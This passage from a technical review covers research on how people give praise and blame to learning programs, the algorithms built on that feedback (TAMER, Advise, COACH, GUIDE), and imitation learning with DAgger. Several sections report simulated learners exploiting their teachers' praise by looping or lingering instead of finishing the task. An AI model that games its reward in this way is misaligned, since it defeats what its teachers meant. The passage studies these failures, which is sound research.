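Ho, Cushman and colleagues (2019), in *People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements*, reanalysed these experiments and added new ones. Because the original slider mixed physical treatment with speech, they gave 40 people a purely physical scale, from a shock to a biscuit, and another 40 a purely verbal one. Thirty-six people in the physical group and 35 in the verbal group gave feedback with at least one loop that a dog would want to repeat, judging by their own account of what dogs prefer. People therefore seem to use physical rewards and punishments in much the same way as verbal ones.

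The most informative experiments replaced the script with real learning programs. In each of three versions, 180 people taught a learner for ten game days. Four of the six programs maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as evidence about which policy the teacher had in mind. In simulations, a teacher who rewarded entering the house and punished wrong turns could train all six. Human teachers got every kind of learner to stay on the path, but were much less successful at getting the reward-maximisers into the house, because those learners walked about on the path, where they received praise. Programs that were better at maximising reward generally did worse at the task.

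A teacher who meant the feedback as an incentive could have fixed this by cutting the rewards along the path. Ho and colleagues found no sign that people did this more for reward-maximisers than for other learners. In one version, people gave slightly larger rewards to the learners that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting them. The results were similar when the learner appeared as a four-year-old boy who had to keep off a white carpet.

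These results are strong evidence against the idea that people carefully plan their feedback as a system of incentives. They are weaker evidence that people intend their feedback as labels. Someone who thinks in incentives but fails to foresee the reward loop would produce the same results, and Ho and colleagues acknowledge that even people who understand reinforcement learning often create such loops by mistake. The live experiments make this explanation less likely because the looping happened in front of the teachers, but a teacher can see a dog wander without realizing that the praise caused it.

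### Praise for getting better

A label depends only on the action and the task, so it should be the same for a beginner and an expert. In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested this with another simulated dog, which had to reach a yellow tile quickly without crossing green ones. They told each online participant that the dog was already "bad", "alright" or "good" at the task and showed examples. A bad dog walked straight through the green, an alright dog took a detour round it, and a good dog took the shortest permitted route. For two rounds the dog behaved as described. In the third round every dog took the detour, and the researchers compared the feedback participants gave for its first step, on a scale from −50 to 50.

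| Dog's earlier behaviour | Median feedback | Mean feedback | Label reading predicts | Comparison reading predicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 24 | 9.8 | Negative | Positive |
| Alright | −23.5 | −18.3 | Negative | About zero |
| Good | −18 | −10.8 | Negative | Negative |

A typical teacher praised a step when it was an improvement and blamed the same step when it was not, a pattern that a fixed label for each step cannot reproduce. MacGlashan and colleagues conclude that the advantage is a good model of human feedback. They note that it would explain useful strategies such as praising an imperfect action while it is still progress and criticising it later, or praising less as a good habit forms.

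The middle row doesn't fit the comparison reading, however. A dog that takes the detour for the third time is doing what it usually does, so its advantage should be about zero, yet the feedback was clearly negative. The feedback should also have been milder than for a good dog that had got worse, but it wasn't. Perhaps people judge a learner against the progress they expect, or they label the step as wrong but make an exception when they want to encourage the learner. The experiment establishes that feedback depends on what the learner did before, but the exact rule is still unknown. The experiment also made the dog's history obvious, which may have strengthened the effect.

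### Rewards for what comes next

All three readings assume that feedback is about something the learner has already done. Thomaz, Hoffman and Breazeal (2006), in *Reinforcement Learning with Human Teachers*, found that people also use it to steer what the learner does next. They asked 18 people to teach Sophie, a simulated Q-learning robot, to bake a cake in a video-game kitchen. Teachers could send a reward between −1 and 1 at any moment and could click on an object to show what the reward was about. The instructions called these rewards feedback and said that teachers could not tell Sophie what to do.

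Many teachers tried to use rewards as hints about what Sophie should do next. The clearest cases, from 15 of the 18 teachers, are rewards given to an empty bowl or tray still on the shelf while Sophie stood facing it. Leaving an empty bowl on the shelf completes no step of the recipe, so such a reward makes sense only as a hint to pick the bowl up. For eight teachers, fewer than half of the object rewards concerned the object Sophie had last used. The program credited these hints to whatever Sophie had just done, such as turning towards the shelf. Clicking on objects made hints easy to give, so fewer teachers may try to give them with a plain pair of buttons. Many people gave up on object rewards during the session and said in interviews that these did not seem to work.

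The number of rewards per action rose over the first three quarters of training, although Thomaz and colleagues had expected teachers to tire and give less feedback over time. Several teachers said they gave more feedback once they realised it was helping, even though Sophie showed no immediate response. A Q-learner often shows what it has learned only when it restarts the task, and people described Sophie as improving in sudden stages.

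People also gave Sophie more praise than blame. On average 69.8% of rewards were positive, and praise already outnumbered blame in the first quarter of training, when Sophie was still doing most things wrong. Thomaz and colleagues suggest that people wanted to encourage her, or that they stopped using negative rewards because she seemed to ignore them.

### Why praise can keep a learner from finishing

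People commonly give the programs they teach more praise than blame. Knox and Stone (2015), in *Framing Reinforcement Learning from Human Reward*, added up the feedback of 46 people who had taught programs either to play Tetris or to drive a simulated car out of a valley. One person gave equal amounts of praise and blame, and the other 45 gave more praise. Those 45 included eight Tetris teachers whose programs could not clear ten lines in a game.

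This is a problem for any far-sighted learner whose task ends at a goal, because reaching the goal also ends the praise. If a learner can keep moving around and earn an average of 0.5 per step forever, the discounted total is 0.5/(1 − γ), which is about 1.7 at a discount factor γ of 0.7, 5 at 0.9 and 50 at 0.99. At 0.99, if each word of praise counts as 1, a teacher would have to make the goal worth more than 50 of them to be sure that the learner would choose to finish. With no discounting, the total is infinite, and no finite reward for finishing is large enough.

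Knox and Stone first tested this on recorded feedback. They trained new learners with different discount factors on each of the reward models learned from the 19 people who had taught the car. At γ = 1, the car never got out of the valley in the time allowed with any of the 19 models, and at 0.99 this happened with 18 of them. The failing learners usually collected more predicted praise than the successful ones. The original teachers had worked with a completely short-sighted learner, though, and might have taught a far-sighted one differently.

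A live experiment addressed that objection. People taught a simulated robot to find water in a maze of 30 cells, and each robot had one of five discount factors from 0 to 1. Success fell steadily as the discount factor rose. Of the 42 reward models learned from these teachers, 35 contained at least one loop with a net positive reward. Even among teachers who gave mostly blame, half created such a loop.

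Knox and Stone found that most teachers gave more blame than praise at discount factors of 0.99 and 1, while Ho and colleagues found that people do not adapt to reward-maximisers. These findings can both be true, because Knox and Stone measured the overall balance of praise and blame, whereas Ho and colleagues measured rewards for correct steps. One teacher did report that the robot responded only to punishment, but a teacher who keeps to the same rule would also punish a circling robot more often, because it makes more wrong moves.

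The obvious remedy is to make the learner short-sighted. At γ = 0 it takes the action with the best immediate feedback, so the reward reading and the label reading coincide and the learner no longer gains by going in loops. Knox and Stone noticed that nearly all earlier projects with human teachers had discounted the future unusually steeply, apparently without recognising a shared pattern. Sophie's discount factor was 0.75, which may help explain why 17 of the 18 teachers succeeded despite their hints and their generosity. The drawback is that the teacher must "micromanage" the learner's behaviour, as Knox, Stone and Breazeal (2013) put it in *Teaching Agents with Human Feedback*.

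Knox and Stone also tried a remedy that keeps the learner far-sighted. They sent the robot back to the start whenever it reached the water and let it treat the whole session as one continuous task. Reaching the water then no longer ended the praise, and learners with a discount factor of 0.99 did at least as well as short-sighted ones. They also seemed to have learned where the goal was, not just how to get there. When Knox and Stone blocked the usual route, 9 of the 19 successfully trained learners at 0.99 found another way, while none did at 0.7 or below. The method depended on a program that could recalculate the value of every cell many times between moves, which is feasible with 30 cells. When the program concentrated on cells near the robot, as programs for larger tasks generally must, it rated familiar, much-praised places above unexplored ones, and success dropped sharply.

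### How far the idea of feedback as communication goes

Ho, MacGlashan and colleagues (2017), in *Social is special*, argue that feedback works best when the learner treats it as information about the value of an action. In one of their examples, a writer whose mentor praises short, clear sentences keeps writing them after the mentor stops reading his work. If the praise were only a reward, the habit should fade when the praise stops. This account also makes sense of the loops, which do no harm to a learner that treats each piece of feedback as a comment on one action.

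Neither the label account nor the comparison account fully predicts how praise declines. A pure label should not weaken, because a correct step is still correct on the hundredth occasion, while a comparison should shrink to nothing once the step is routine. The 2019 paper includes a longer version of the scripted experiment, in which the dog walked perfectly for seven consecutive days before it walked the loop. By then the loop's average feedback had fallen to +0.19, which was indistinguishable from zero. Each correct step on the path still earned roughly 0.4, not far below a full word of praise, which lies between the two predictions. Sophie's teachers gave feedback more often as time went on, but that measures how often they spoke, not how warmly.

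It is also unclear why some teachers used state training. Ho and colleagues suggest that these teachers were starting with a simpler lesson, "stay on the path", or that they expected the dog to recognise that all path tiles are alike. Many people may also use "good" to mean acceptable rather than best. *Policy Shaping with Human Teachers* offers some support for this from a version of the video game Pac-Man. Feedback from 26 people trained the learner better than feedback from a program that judged every move against a single winning policy, perhaps because the people did not discourage other ways of winning. Praising any acceptable action can therefore help when a task has several good solutions, but on the garden path it gives the dog no reason to go inside.

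Rewards are not arbitrary signals either. Ho and colleagues point out that a biscuit can mean "correct" partly because dogs like biscuits, and few people would think of using a shock to mean it. They expect that people often mix incentives with communication. They chose their task because a sensible use of labels creates a loop in it, so the task cannot measure how common each motive is in ordinary teaching.

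Most of the evidence comes from people paid a dollar or two to click through a tiny grid. They knew that the dogs and the boy were not real, and they lost nothing by punishing them. Ho and colleagues reason that real dogs and children probably understand feedback as communication, because they are good at getting rewards and people would otherwise be hopeless at teaching them. That is plausible but untested, and owners and parents can also teach by demonstrating, explaining or using a lead. Human learners certainly consider more than how pleasant praise is. In experiments by the psychologist Wulf-Uwe Meyer and others, which Ho and colleagues cite, people took praise as a bad sign when it came from a teacher who already knew how able they were.

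People in the dog experiments were not told that they were teaching a machine. Those in the studies with Sophie and the maze robot were, and they showed the same generosity with praise, but the studies did not test whether they meant it as a label. What teachers mean may also depend on their instructions. In the Pac-Man study, changing either the instructions or the way the program interpreted silence changed how useful the feedback was.

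## Algorithms that learn from praise and blame

Designers of a learning program have to choose a precise meaning for feedback such as "good". Among three well-known designs, TAMER treats feedback as a score for an action, Advise treats it as a possibly mistaken judgment of whether the action was right, and COACH treats it as a comparison with what the learner usually does. None of the three treats praise as a reward for the learner to accumulate.

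### TAMER: predicting what the teacher will praise

*TAMER* (Knox and Stone, 2008), short for "Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement", describes a learner that predicts its teacher's feedback. A model Ĥ(s, a) estimates the feedback the teacher would give for action a in state s, and the learner takes the action with the highest estimate. When feedback h arrives, the learner calculates the error h − Ĥ(s, a) and adjusts the model to reduce it. If the teacher gives no feedback, the model stays the same, because the teacher may have looked away or may already be satisfied.

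The learner considers only the next piece of feedback and doesn't add up what might follow, because, Knox and Stone argue, the teacher has already thought about the consequences. In the four-cell row, a sensible teacher says "good" to a move right from cell 1 even though the goal is still three moves away. The problem is therefore ordinary supervised learning, and the program doesn't have to work out which of many earlier actions led to a late reward. It can often do without random exploration too. If the teacher keeps scolding an action, its estimate falls below that of some other action, which the learner then tries. But this won't uncover a good action that the teacher doesn't know about.

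Feedback takes time to arrive, and a fast learner will have moved on by then. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, therefore spread each piece of feedback over several recent steps. They choose a probability density f for the teacher's delay. A step that began t₁ seconds before the feedback and ended t₂ seconds before it receives credit equal to the probability that the teacher meant that step:

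c = ∫ f(x) dx, from x = t₂ to x = t₁

For a simulated car that acted about every 0.15 seconds, the researchers assumed that the teacher's feedback was equally likely to come at any delay between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds. If the teacher presses "good" just as a step ends, that step gets no credit, the one before it gets 25%, and the two before that get 37.5% each. The program compares the feedback with the credit-weighted sum of its predictions for these steps and adjusts the model to reduce the difference.

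Nine people taught TAMER learners to play Tetris. Each action was the final placement of a falling piece, and the teachers had time to judge every one. The program described the board with 22 numbers, such as the column heights and the number of holes. After two practice runs, the teachers trained learners that cleared an average of 65.89 lines per game by the third game. The best comparable program that learned from the game's own reward needed about 120 games to reach 50 lines. Programs that searched directly for good policies eventually cleared hundreds of thousands of lines, but they learned nothing in their first 100 to 500 games. Most teachers had stopped giving feedback by the end of the fifth game because they didn't think they could improve the play.

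In the car task, known as Mountain Car, a car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough momentum to climb out. Knox and Stone compared two versions of Sarsa(λ), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, with learners taught by 19 people. One version was tuned to do well over three attempts and the other over 20. The taught cars reached the goal sooner on average than the three-attempt version. They also beat the 20-attempt version for the first five attempts, after which the two were about equal. Cars with the five worst teachers did somewhat worse than the 20-attempt version. The four teachers without a computer science background did at least as well as the other 15.

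In both experiments, agents learned quickly at first and then plateaued. This makes TAMER more attractive when failures are expensive, as with a physical robot, than when a program can practise millions of times in a simulator.

### Adding a task reward to TAMER

TAMER ignores the task reward, so nothing corrects a teacher who is wrong. Knox and Stone (2010), in *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning*, took two finished feedback models from the car experiment, a typical one and the best of the 19. They then tried eight ways of using each model to help a Sarsa(λ) learner over 500 attempts. The most successful, later called action biasing, leaves the reward alone and picks the action with the highest value of

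Q(s, a) + wĤ(s, a)

The weight w shrinks by 2% after each attempt, so it halves about every 34 attempts. Behboudian and colleagues' later method for advice uses almost the same rule. It adds the long-run total of the advice, whereas Knox and Stone add the feedback predicted for a single action.

Two other methods also beat Sarsa(λ) alone, whichever feedback model they used. One took the action with the highest predicted feedback with a probability that fell over time, and the other added wĤ to the task reward. Like action biasing, both gradually reduced the teacher's influence. The method that turned the feedback into a potential had the least effect. It used the highest predicted feedback in each state as that state's potential, which discards the ranking of the actions, and Knox and Stone suggest that this ranking holds most of the information in feedback.

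The learner's starting estimates also affected its performance. Estimates of 0 pushed it towards untried actions, as in Koenig and Simmons's searches, and so away from the ones the teacher preferred. Estimates of about −120, roughly what a good policy earns, worked better. With that start, most of the methods that improved on Sarsa(λ)'s final performance still did so when Sarsa(λ) had twice as many attempts. The experiment covered one simple task, so the ranking of the eight methods may not hold on other tasks.

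### Advise: counting votes for an action

Knox and Stone had to choose how heavily to weigh the teacher. Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues (2013), in *Policy Shaping*, derive the weight from the reliability of the feedback. Their method, Advise, assumes that the teacher knows the right action but that each "right" or "wrong" label matches the teacher's knowledge only with probability C. Let Δ be the number of "right" labels an action has received minus the number of "wrong" ones. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives the probability that the action is optimal:

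C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ)

If feedback is 80% reliable, each extra approval multiplies the odds by 0.8/0.2 = 4. One more approval than disapprovals gives a probability of 0.8, and three more give odds of 64 to 1, a probability of about 0.985. Equal numbers give 0.5, however many there are.

In practice, Advise assumes that each state has only one right action, so evidence against one action supports the others. It rates each action in proportion to C^Δ(1 − C)^Σ, where Σ is the sum of the other actions' Δ values. If "right" has a Δ of 3 in some cell and "left" has −1, the odds in favour of "right" rise to 256 to 1.

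The learner also practises with the task reward, using a form of Q-learning that tracks how uncertain each estimate is. From these estimates it computes the probability that each action is best, multiplies this by the rating from the feedback, and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose the estimates give "left" a 70% chance of being best and "right" a 30% chance, but "right" has three net approvals and "left" has no labels. The products are in the ratio 0.3 × 64 to 0.7 × 1, so the learner chooses "right" about 96% of the time. If further practice makes it nearly certain that "left" is better, that can outweigh the approvals.

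Griffith and colleagues tested Advise with a simulated teacher, which let them control how often it gave feedback and how often the feedback was correct. The learners played 300 games of either Pac-Man on a 5 × 5 grid or Frogger, in which a frog crosses a road, on a 4 × 4 grid. On the scale below, 0 is the performance of a learner with no teacher and 1 is the maximum possible.

| Feedback | Game | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping |
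|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every move, always correct | Pac-Man | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.54 |
| Every move, always correct | Frogger | 0.45 | 0.16 | 0.11 |
| Half of moves, 80% correct | Pac-Man | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| Half of moves, 80% correct | Frogger | 0.22 | 0.09 | 0.05 |

Advise was clearly best with perfect feedback, but it came last of these three in Pac-Man with imperfect feedback. Its more dependable advantage is that it needs less tuning. When Griffith and colleagues enlarged Frogger to a 6 × 6 grid without changing any settings, Advise still helped, but the other methods made almost no difference. Reward shaping also sent some learners into endless loops.

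Advise needs only one number, C, but it has to be roughly right. When the true reliability was 0.8 but the program assumed 0.55, the benefit almost disappeared, because three net approvals then give a probability of only 65% that an action is right. Assuming perfect reliability sped up learning in these tests, but Griffith and colleagues warn that overestimates can lead to a worse final policy, especially if feedback is rare. The formula also assumes that mistakes are independent. A person who misunderstands the task repeats the same mistake, and each repetition makes the learner more confident in the wrong action.

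A reviewer for NeurIPS, which accepted the paper, objected that counting labels still converts feedback into values. Counting does turn labels into numbers, but the learner never passes the count for one action back to earlier actions. It therefore can't gain by repeating a loop of approved actions, whereas it can when praise is treated as a reward.

### COACH: the teacher as critic

MacGlashan and colleagues designed COACH, short for "Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans", around their finding that people praise improvement. It is a policy-gradient method, which means that it adjusts the policy directly. The policy depends on a list of parameters θ, and the gradient ∇ log π(s, a) is the direction in which to change them to make action a more probable. A standard update is

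θ ← θ + α Advπ(s, a) ∇ log π(s, a)

so actions that are better than the learner's average become more probable and worse ones become less so. Most programs of this type contain a "critic" that estimates the advantage from the task reward. COACH gives the critic's job to the teacher and puts the feedback f where the advantage stood:

θ ← θ + αf ∇ log π(s, a)

Suppose a learner keeps a preference score for each of two actions, turns the scores into probabilities with softmax, and starts at 50% for each. With α = 1, one "good" worth 1 raises the chosen action's probability to 73%, and a second raises it to 82%. If the teacher's feedback equals the advantage, these updates move the policy towards a local optimum. A real teacher can't calculate the advantage and has to judge the current policy by watching the learner.

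COACH handles delay by matching feedback with the action taken a fixed number of steps earlier. It also keeps a fading record of recent gradients, called an eligibility trace, so that one piece of feedback can affect a whole sequence of actions:

e ← λe + ∇ log π(s, a)

The program then moves θ by αfe. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how quickly older actions fade.

MacGlashan and colleagues tried this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot that chose one of five actions every 33 milliseconds from camera images. The teacher, a co-author, sent +1, +4 or −1 with a game controller. For +1 and −1, the record of a past action lost half its strength in about half a second. For +4 this took nearly four minutes, so a +4 could reinforce everything the robot had just done. The robot learned five behaviours in under two minutes each.

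Two of the behaviours depended on techniques familiar to animal trainers. To make the robot travel back and forth between a ball and a cylinder, the teacher trained it with each object separately and then put both in view. To make it approach the cylinder, the teacher first taught it to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and gave feedback of +4 when the robot arrived. A TAMER learner with the same inputs learned the three simpler behaviours but neither of these two. It tended to forget old lessons when the teacher moved on to new ones.

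MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to the way TAMER handles weaker praise. For example, the model might predict 4 for staying still and 2 for moving forward because the teacher praised staying still many times in quick succession. If the teacher then gives a single "good" worth 1 for staying still, the error is 1 − 4 = −3, so the praise lowers the prediction. Enough of this praise could push the prediction for staying still below the one for moving forward. In practice, a single reward for correctly staying still was enough to make the robot move forward. COACH can't fail this way because positive feedback always makes the action more probable.

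The robot study shows what COACH can do with a skilled teacher, but it is a weak test of how well ordinary people could use it. The teacher was a co-author who knew how the algorithm worked and deliberately reduced praise as the robot learned each behavior, which suits COACH but causes problems for TAMER.

### Feedback of a kind the algorithm did not expect

A learner's designers can't be sure which kind of feedback a teacher will give. In *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021) studied three kinds: the immediate task reward, a label of 1 for right and 0 for wrong, and the advantage. They found that COACH with an eligibility trace adds up later feedback without discounting it, a flaw that the original convergence argument had not covered. Suppose one route pays 4 now and 10 a step later, and another pays 10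 at once. The slower route is better only if the discount factor is above 0.6, but COACH prefers it regardless.

Their corrected version, E-COACH, multiplies feedback at step t of an episode by γᵗ and stops the trace from fading. Shah and colleagues proved that it converges for all three kinds of feedback. They expect the original COACH to converge too if the feedback is the advantage, although their abstract lists that case among COACH's failures. Advantages average to zero over the actions a policy takes, so later feedback adds noise to the trace but doesn't bias it.

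However, the proof for labels assumes that a learner doing everything right collects a 1 at every step forever, and many tasks end at a goal. In the four-cell row with γ = 0.9, going straight to the goal earns four 1s, worth 3.4 after discounting. A learner that walks to cell 4 and then moves back and forth between cells 3 and 4 forever earns 6.2. The simulated dogs stayed out of the house for the same reason. Scoring wrong moves as −1 would fix the problem in the row, though not in every task. If each piece of feedback affects only the action it judges, with no trace, the incentive to loop disappears, but the learner can no longer learn from delayed rewards.

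The table combines Shah and colleagues' results with this restriction.

| Algorithm | Immediate task reward | Right (1) or wrong (0) | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Finds the best policy | Finds the teacher's policy if the task never ends | Worked in a test, but without a proof |
| TAMER | Ignores later rewards | Works if it explores enough | Conflicting results |
| COACH | Ignores the discount | May settle on a poor policy | Should converge |
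| E-COACH | Converges | Converges if the task never ends | Converges |

The four-cell row shows why TAMER fails with the task reward. Every move from cells 1 to 3 earns −1, whether left or right, so a learner that looks only at immediate feedback has no reason to prefer "right" until it reaches cell 4. TAMER's results with the advantage are less clear. It struggled on Shah and colleagues' 10 × 10 grid, but they cite other experiments by MacGlashan and colleagues in which it did well.

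Shah and colleagues did not test Advise, but its formula shows how it would respond. Praise that fades as a habit forms does no harm, because Advise ignores silence. Praise for improvement causes more trouble. If an owner says "good" ten times when the dog takes the long way round the lawn and then starts to expect better, Advise needs ten rebukes just to bring the odds that the route is right back to even. COACH would start to reverse the habit with the first rebuke.

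### Learning from images

The early learners relied on short descriptions of the task that engineers had written by hand. In *Deep TAMER*, Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues (2017) replaced TAMER's simple linear model with a neural network that took screen images of the Atari game Bowling as input. Such a network normally needs far more data than a person can supply, so before any teaching, they trained part of it to compress the images into 100 numbers. During teaching, the program also stored all the feedback and trained the network on it repeatedly.

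Nine people each taught a learner for 15 minutes, giving roughly 1,000 pieces of feedback. The learners' average score passed the teachers' average after seven minutes, and six of the nine learners ended up playing better than their teachers, which suggests that people can judge a game better than they can play it. The original TAMER learned nothing useful from the same images. Two deep reinforcement learning programs also failed in 15 minutes, and earlier work had found that they still hadn't learned a successful policy after tens of millions of steps. Teachers tended to wait until the pins had fallen before responding, so a delay window of up to four seconds worked better than one concentrated on the first second.

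Arumugam, Lee and colleagues (2019), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, did the same for COACH in the video game Minecraft. Their program, Deep COACH, also compresses the images in advance and reuses stored feedback. An extra term in the update keeps the action probabilities close together, so that a few pieces of feedback can change which action is most likely. Without this term, the original COACH sometimes got stuck repeating one action, whatever the teacher did.

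Two of the co-authors taught the learners to walk to a gold block and to patrol the edge of a room clockwise. Each task took 10 to 15 minutes and fewer than 100 pieces of feedback. Deep TAMER also learned to reach the block reliably, but it needed a lot of feedback before its behaviour changed. On patrol it often stopped, and in some runs it lost what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH had lapses too, but it usually corrected them.

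Reusing old feedback fits TAMER's interpretation better than COACH's. The teacher may have given a stored "good" to a step that was an improvement at the time but is now a mistake. Deep COACH adjusts for the change in how likely the learner is to take the action, but this does not update the teacher's opinion.

### GUIDE and a stand-in for the teacher

*GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024) returned to treating feedback as reward. The teacher moves a mouse pointer over a scale to give a continuous score while the learner acts. The program shifts the scores back by one or two seconds to allow for reaction time and adds them to the task reward. A standard deep reinforcement learning algorithm then trains the learner on the sum. Meanwhile, a second neural network learns to predict the teacher's score for each state and action. When the teacher leaves, training continues with this network's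 predicted scores.

Fifty people with no experience of the tasks or the algorithm taught learners for 10 minutes per task, and the stand-in then taught for another 10. The tasks were a version of Bowling, finding treasure in a maze, and catching a hider in a maze. The maze tasks gave 10 points for success and subtracted 1 per step. In Bowling, all the methods did about equally well. In the mazes, GUIDE's success rates were up to 30% higher than the same algorithm achieved without a teacher, and it matched that algorithm's final performance in half the training time. These figures come from the 15 teachers who scored highest on cognitive tests, but the average over all 50 also beat the untaught learner by a wide margin.

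GUIDE also beat an improved version of Deep TAMER by up to 40 percentage points on average. But GUIDE also had the task reward, which Deep TAMER did not, so the comparison doesn't show that feedback is better interpreted as reward. A more informative result is that after two minutes of teaching, GUIDE's learners uncovered the treasure maze faster than untaught ones, though the difference had largely disappeared by the end of training. This fits Vastola and Rajan's theory that help is most valuable for getting a learner near the reward.

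The scores are not differences of potentials, so GUIDE has no guarantee against learners that linger to collect praise. The treasure and hide-and-seek episodes lasted at most 15 seconds, which limits how much a learner could gain by lingering, so longer tasks would be a harder test.

Zhang and colleagues checked the stand-in mainly by inspecting its predictions on new episodes, so its contribution to the later gains is unclear. It also can't reproduce praise for improvement, because it gives an action in a given state the same score whether the learner is a beginner or an expert. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) addresses teachers' shifting standards by converting the scores into comparisons between pieces of behaviour judged close together in time. A score of 0.6 early in training may indicate worse behaviour than a score of 0.4 later on, but two scores given seconds apart probably reflect the same standard.

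Other recent work tries to make feedback easier to give. *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that a simple "good" or "bad" takes little effort but carries little information, so robots need more of it. Its experiment compares feedback that the system requests with feedback that people volunteer. *Aligning Humans and Robots via Reinforcement Learning from Implicit Human Feedback* (2025) replaces deliberate feedback with a reward derived from a person's brain signals at each step. In a simulation where a robot arm moved objects around obstacles, this worked much better than a sparse reward and about as well as a dense one.

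Besides approving or disapproving, teachers can correct the learner by showing it what it should have done. *Interactive Imitation Learning for Dexterous Robotic Manipulation* (2025), a survey, reports promising results from combining such corrections with evaluations, which let the teacher throw out bad examples before the learner copies them.

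## Copying demonstrations and how errors build up

A demonstration shows the learner the right action directly, whereas a teacher who says "good" or "bad" can only judge actions the learner has already tried. Behavioural cloning, the simplest way to learn from demonstrations, needs no reward or trial and error. It uses ordinary supervised learning to train a policy to predict the action the teacher took in each state the teacher encountered.

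The usual loss is a sum over every recorded pair of state s and action a:

L(π) = −Σ log π(s, a)

If the learner gives the teacher's action a probability of 0.9, that step adds about 0.1 to the log loss. If the probability is 0.1, the step adds about 2.3. A cruder loss counts the steps where the learner and the teacher disagree. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, note that the log loss is also the basis for training language models, where the state is the text so far and the action is the next word or part of a word.

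### Why good driving makes incomplete training data

*ALVINN* (Pomerleau, 1989) describes one of the first learners of this kind, a neural network that steered a converted Chevy van at Carnegie Mellon University. After training on 1,200 computer-generated pictures of roads, the network drove the van along a 400-metre path through a wood at half a metre per second. Pomerleau hoped to train the next version on a human driver, but foresaw that a person who drives well would stay in the middle of the road and so never demonstrate how to get back there.

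The next version did learn from a driver, as Pomerleau (1991) describes in *Efficient Training of Artificial Neural Networks for Autonomous Navigation*. While a person drove at about 4 miles per hour, the network learned to predict the steering direction from camera images of 30 × 32 pixels. Training took about five minutes. Without a remedy, a small steering error would have taken the van slightly off centre, where the road looked different from anything in the training data. The network would have steered less reliably there, and the van could have drifted further. This problem, in which the learner's own actions lead it into states that the demonstrations never covered, is called distribution shift.

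Pomerleau created the missing data with a program that shifted each camera image seven times to the left and seven times to the right, in steps of 25 centimetres, and corrected the steering direction to match. The network could also forget how to take bends during long straight stretches, so the program kept a varied set of 200 images and replaced only 15 at a time. The trained network drove at up to 20 miles per hour, the van's top speed, and could handle parts of the road that it had never encountered. However, the method depended on using geometry to calculate both what the camera would have recorded from another position and how the driver should have steered there, which is impossible for most tasks.

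### How a small error rate becomes a large cost

A learner that disagrees with its teacher on only 1% of the steps along the teacher's path can make far more than one mistake in 100 steps when it acts on its own. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain why in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*.

Let a task last T steps, each costing between 0 and 1. Let εₜ be the chance of a mistake at step t on the teacher's path, and let ε be the average of these chances, so that they add up to Tε. Until its first mistake, the learner is still on the teacher's path. In the worst case, that mistake takes it somewhere unfamiliar, and every remaining step costs 1 more than it would have cost the teacher. A mistake at any step can therefore add at most T to the total, which gives

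extra cost ≤ T × (ε₁ + ε₂ + … + ε_T) = T × Tε = T²ε

With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the limit is 100, which means failing at every step. Suppose a learner always gets the first step wrong but would get the other 99 right on the teacher's path. Its average error on that path is 1%, yet it can reach the limit if it never recovers from the first mistake. When the mistakes are spread evenly, the total is lower, but still far worse than one bad step.

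| Task of 100 steps with a 1% error rate | Expected extra cost |
|---|---|
| A mistake affects only its own step | 1 |
| A second mistake cancels the first | About 29 |
| The first mistake ruins every later step | About 37 |
| All the risk falls on the first step, which ruins the rest | 100 |

More demonstrations of the same kind reduce ε but may not include the states that follow a mistake. Ross and colleagues trained a simple controller from a person's driving to steer a go-kart in a video game where the kart can fall off a floating track. Extra laps from the person did not reduce the number of falls, because the laps were nearly identical. In a test with Super Mario Bros., the demonstrator was a planning program that always jumped well before an obstacle. The cloned Mario often ended up pressed against obstacles and had no example of how to escape.

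### Asking what the teacher would have done

Ross and colleagues proposed collecting the teacher's answers in the states the learner reaches. Their algorithm is called DAgger, short for "Dataset Aggregation".

1. Train a policy on the teacher's demonstrations.
2. Let the learner act on this policy and record the states it reaches.
3. Ask the teacher for the right action in each of those states.
4. Add the answers to all the earlier data, retrain and go back to step 2.

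In early rounds, the program can let the teacher choose some of the actions, so that a poor first policy does not fill the data with irrelevant states. After the last round, it keeps whichever policy did best in testing.

To see why this helps, imagine a run in which the learner controls the first few steps and the teacher finishes the task. Giving the learner one more step changes one decision. If the learner's choice there differs from the teacher's, the total cost rises by at most some amount u, because the teacher takes over straight afterwards. Now let ε be the learner's error rate in the states it reaches by itself. Handing over all T steps one at a time then adds at most

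extra cost ≤ uTε

In the example, this limit is u × 100 × 0.01 = u. If a good driver can recover from any single mistake at a cost of 3, the learner's extra cost is at most 3. If the road runs along a cliff and even a good driver can't recover from one wrong turn, u is about 100, and the limit is no better than before.

The two values of ε measure different things, and the one for DAgger may be larger because the learner has to handle good and bad situations with a single policy. The guarantee also requires that some policy available to the learner fit the teacher's answers across all the rounds, and that the training method do nearly as well as that policy over time. Even with unlimited data in each round, the number of rounds has to grow roughly in proportion to uT. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of robot learning, stresses that these results do not guarantee good performance from limited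 data.

In the go-kart test, DAgger almost eliminated falls after five rounds of one lap each and eliminated them after 15. With DAgger, Mario travelled about 3,000 of a possible 4,200 or so units per stage, further than with any other method Ross and colleagues tried. *Plan-Conditioned Imitation for Robust Object Retrieval under Self-Occlusion in Dense Clutter* (2026) shows that, for a robot that retrieves objects from clutter, the extra data DAgger collects does not by itself explain the gains. The robot succeeded 66.7% of the time when trained on 26,373 labels from the teacher's own runs, and 87.8% of the time when trained on the same number of labels with some taken from the learner's runs. With 111,555 labels from the teacher's runs alone, it succeeded 78.8% of the time.

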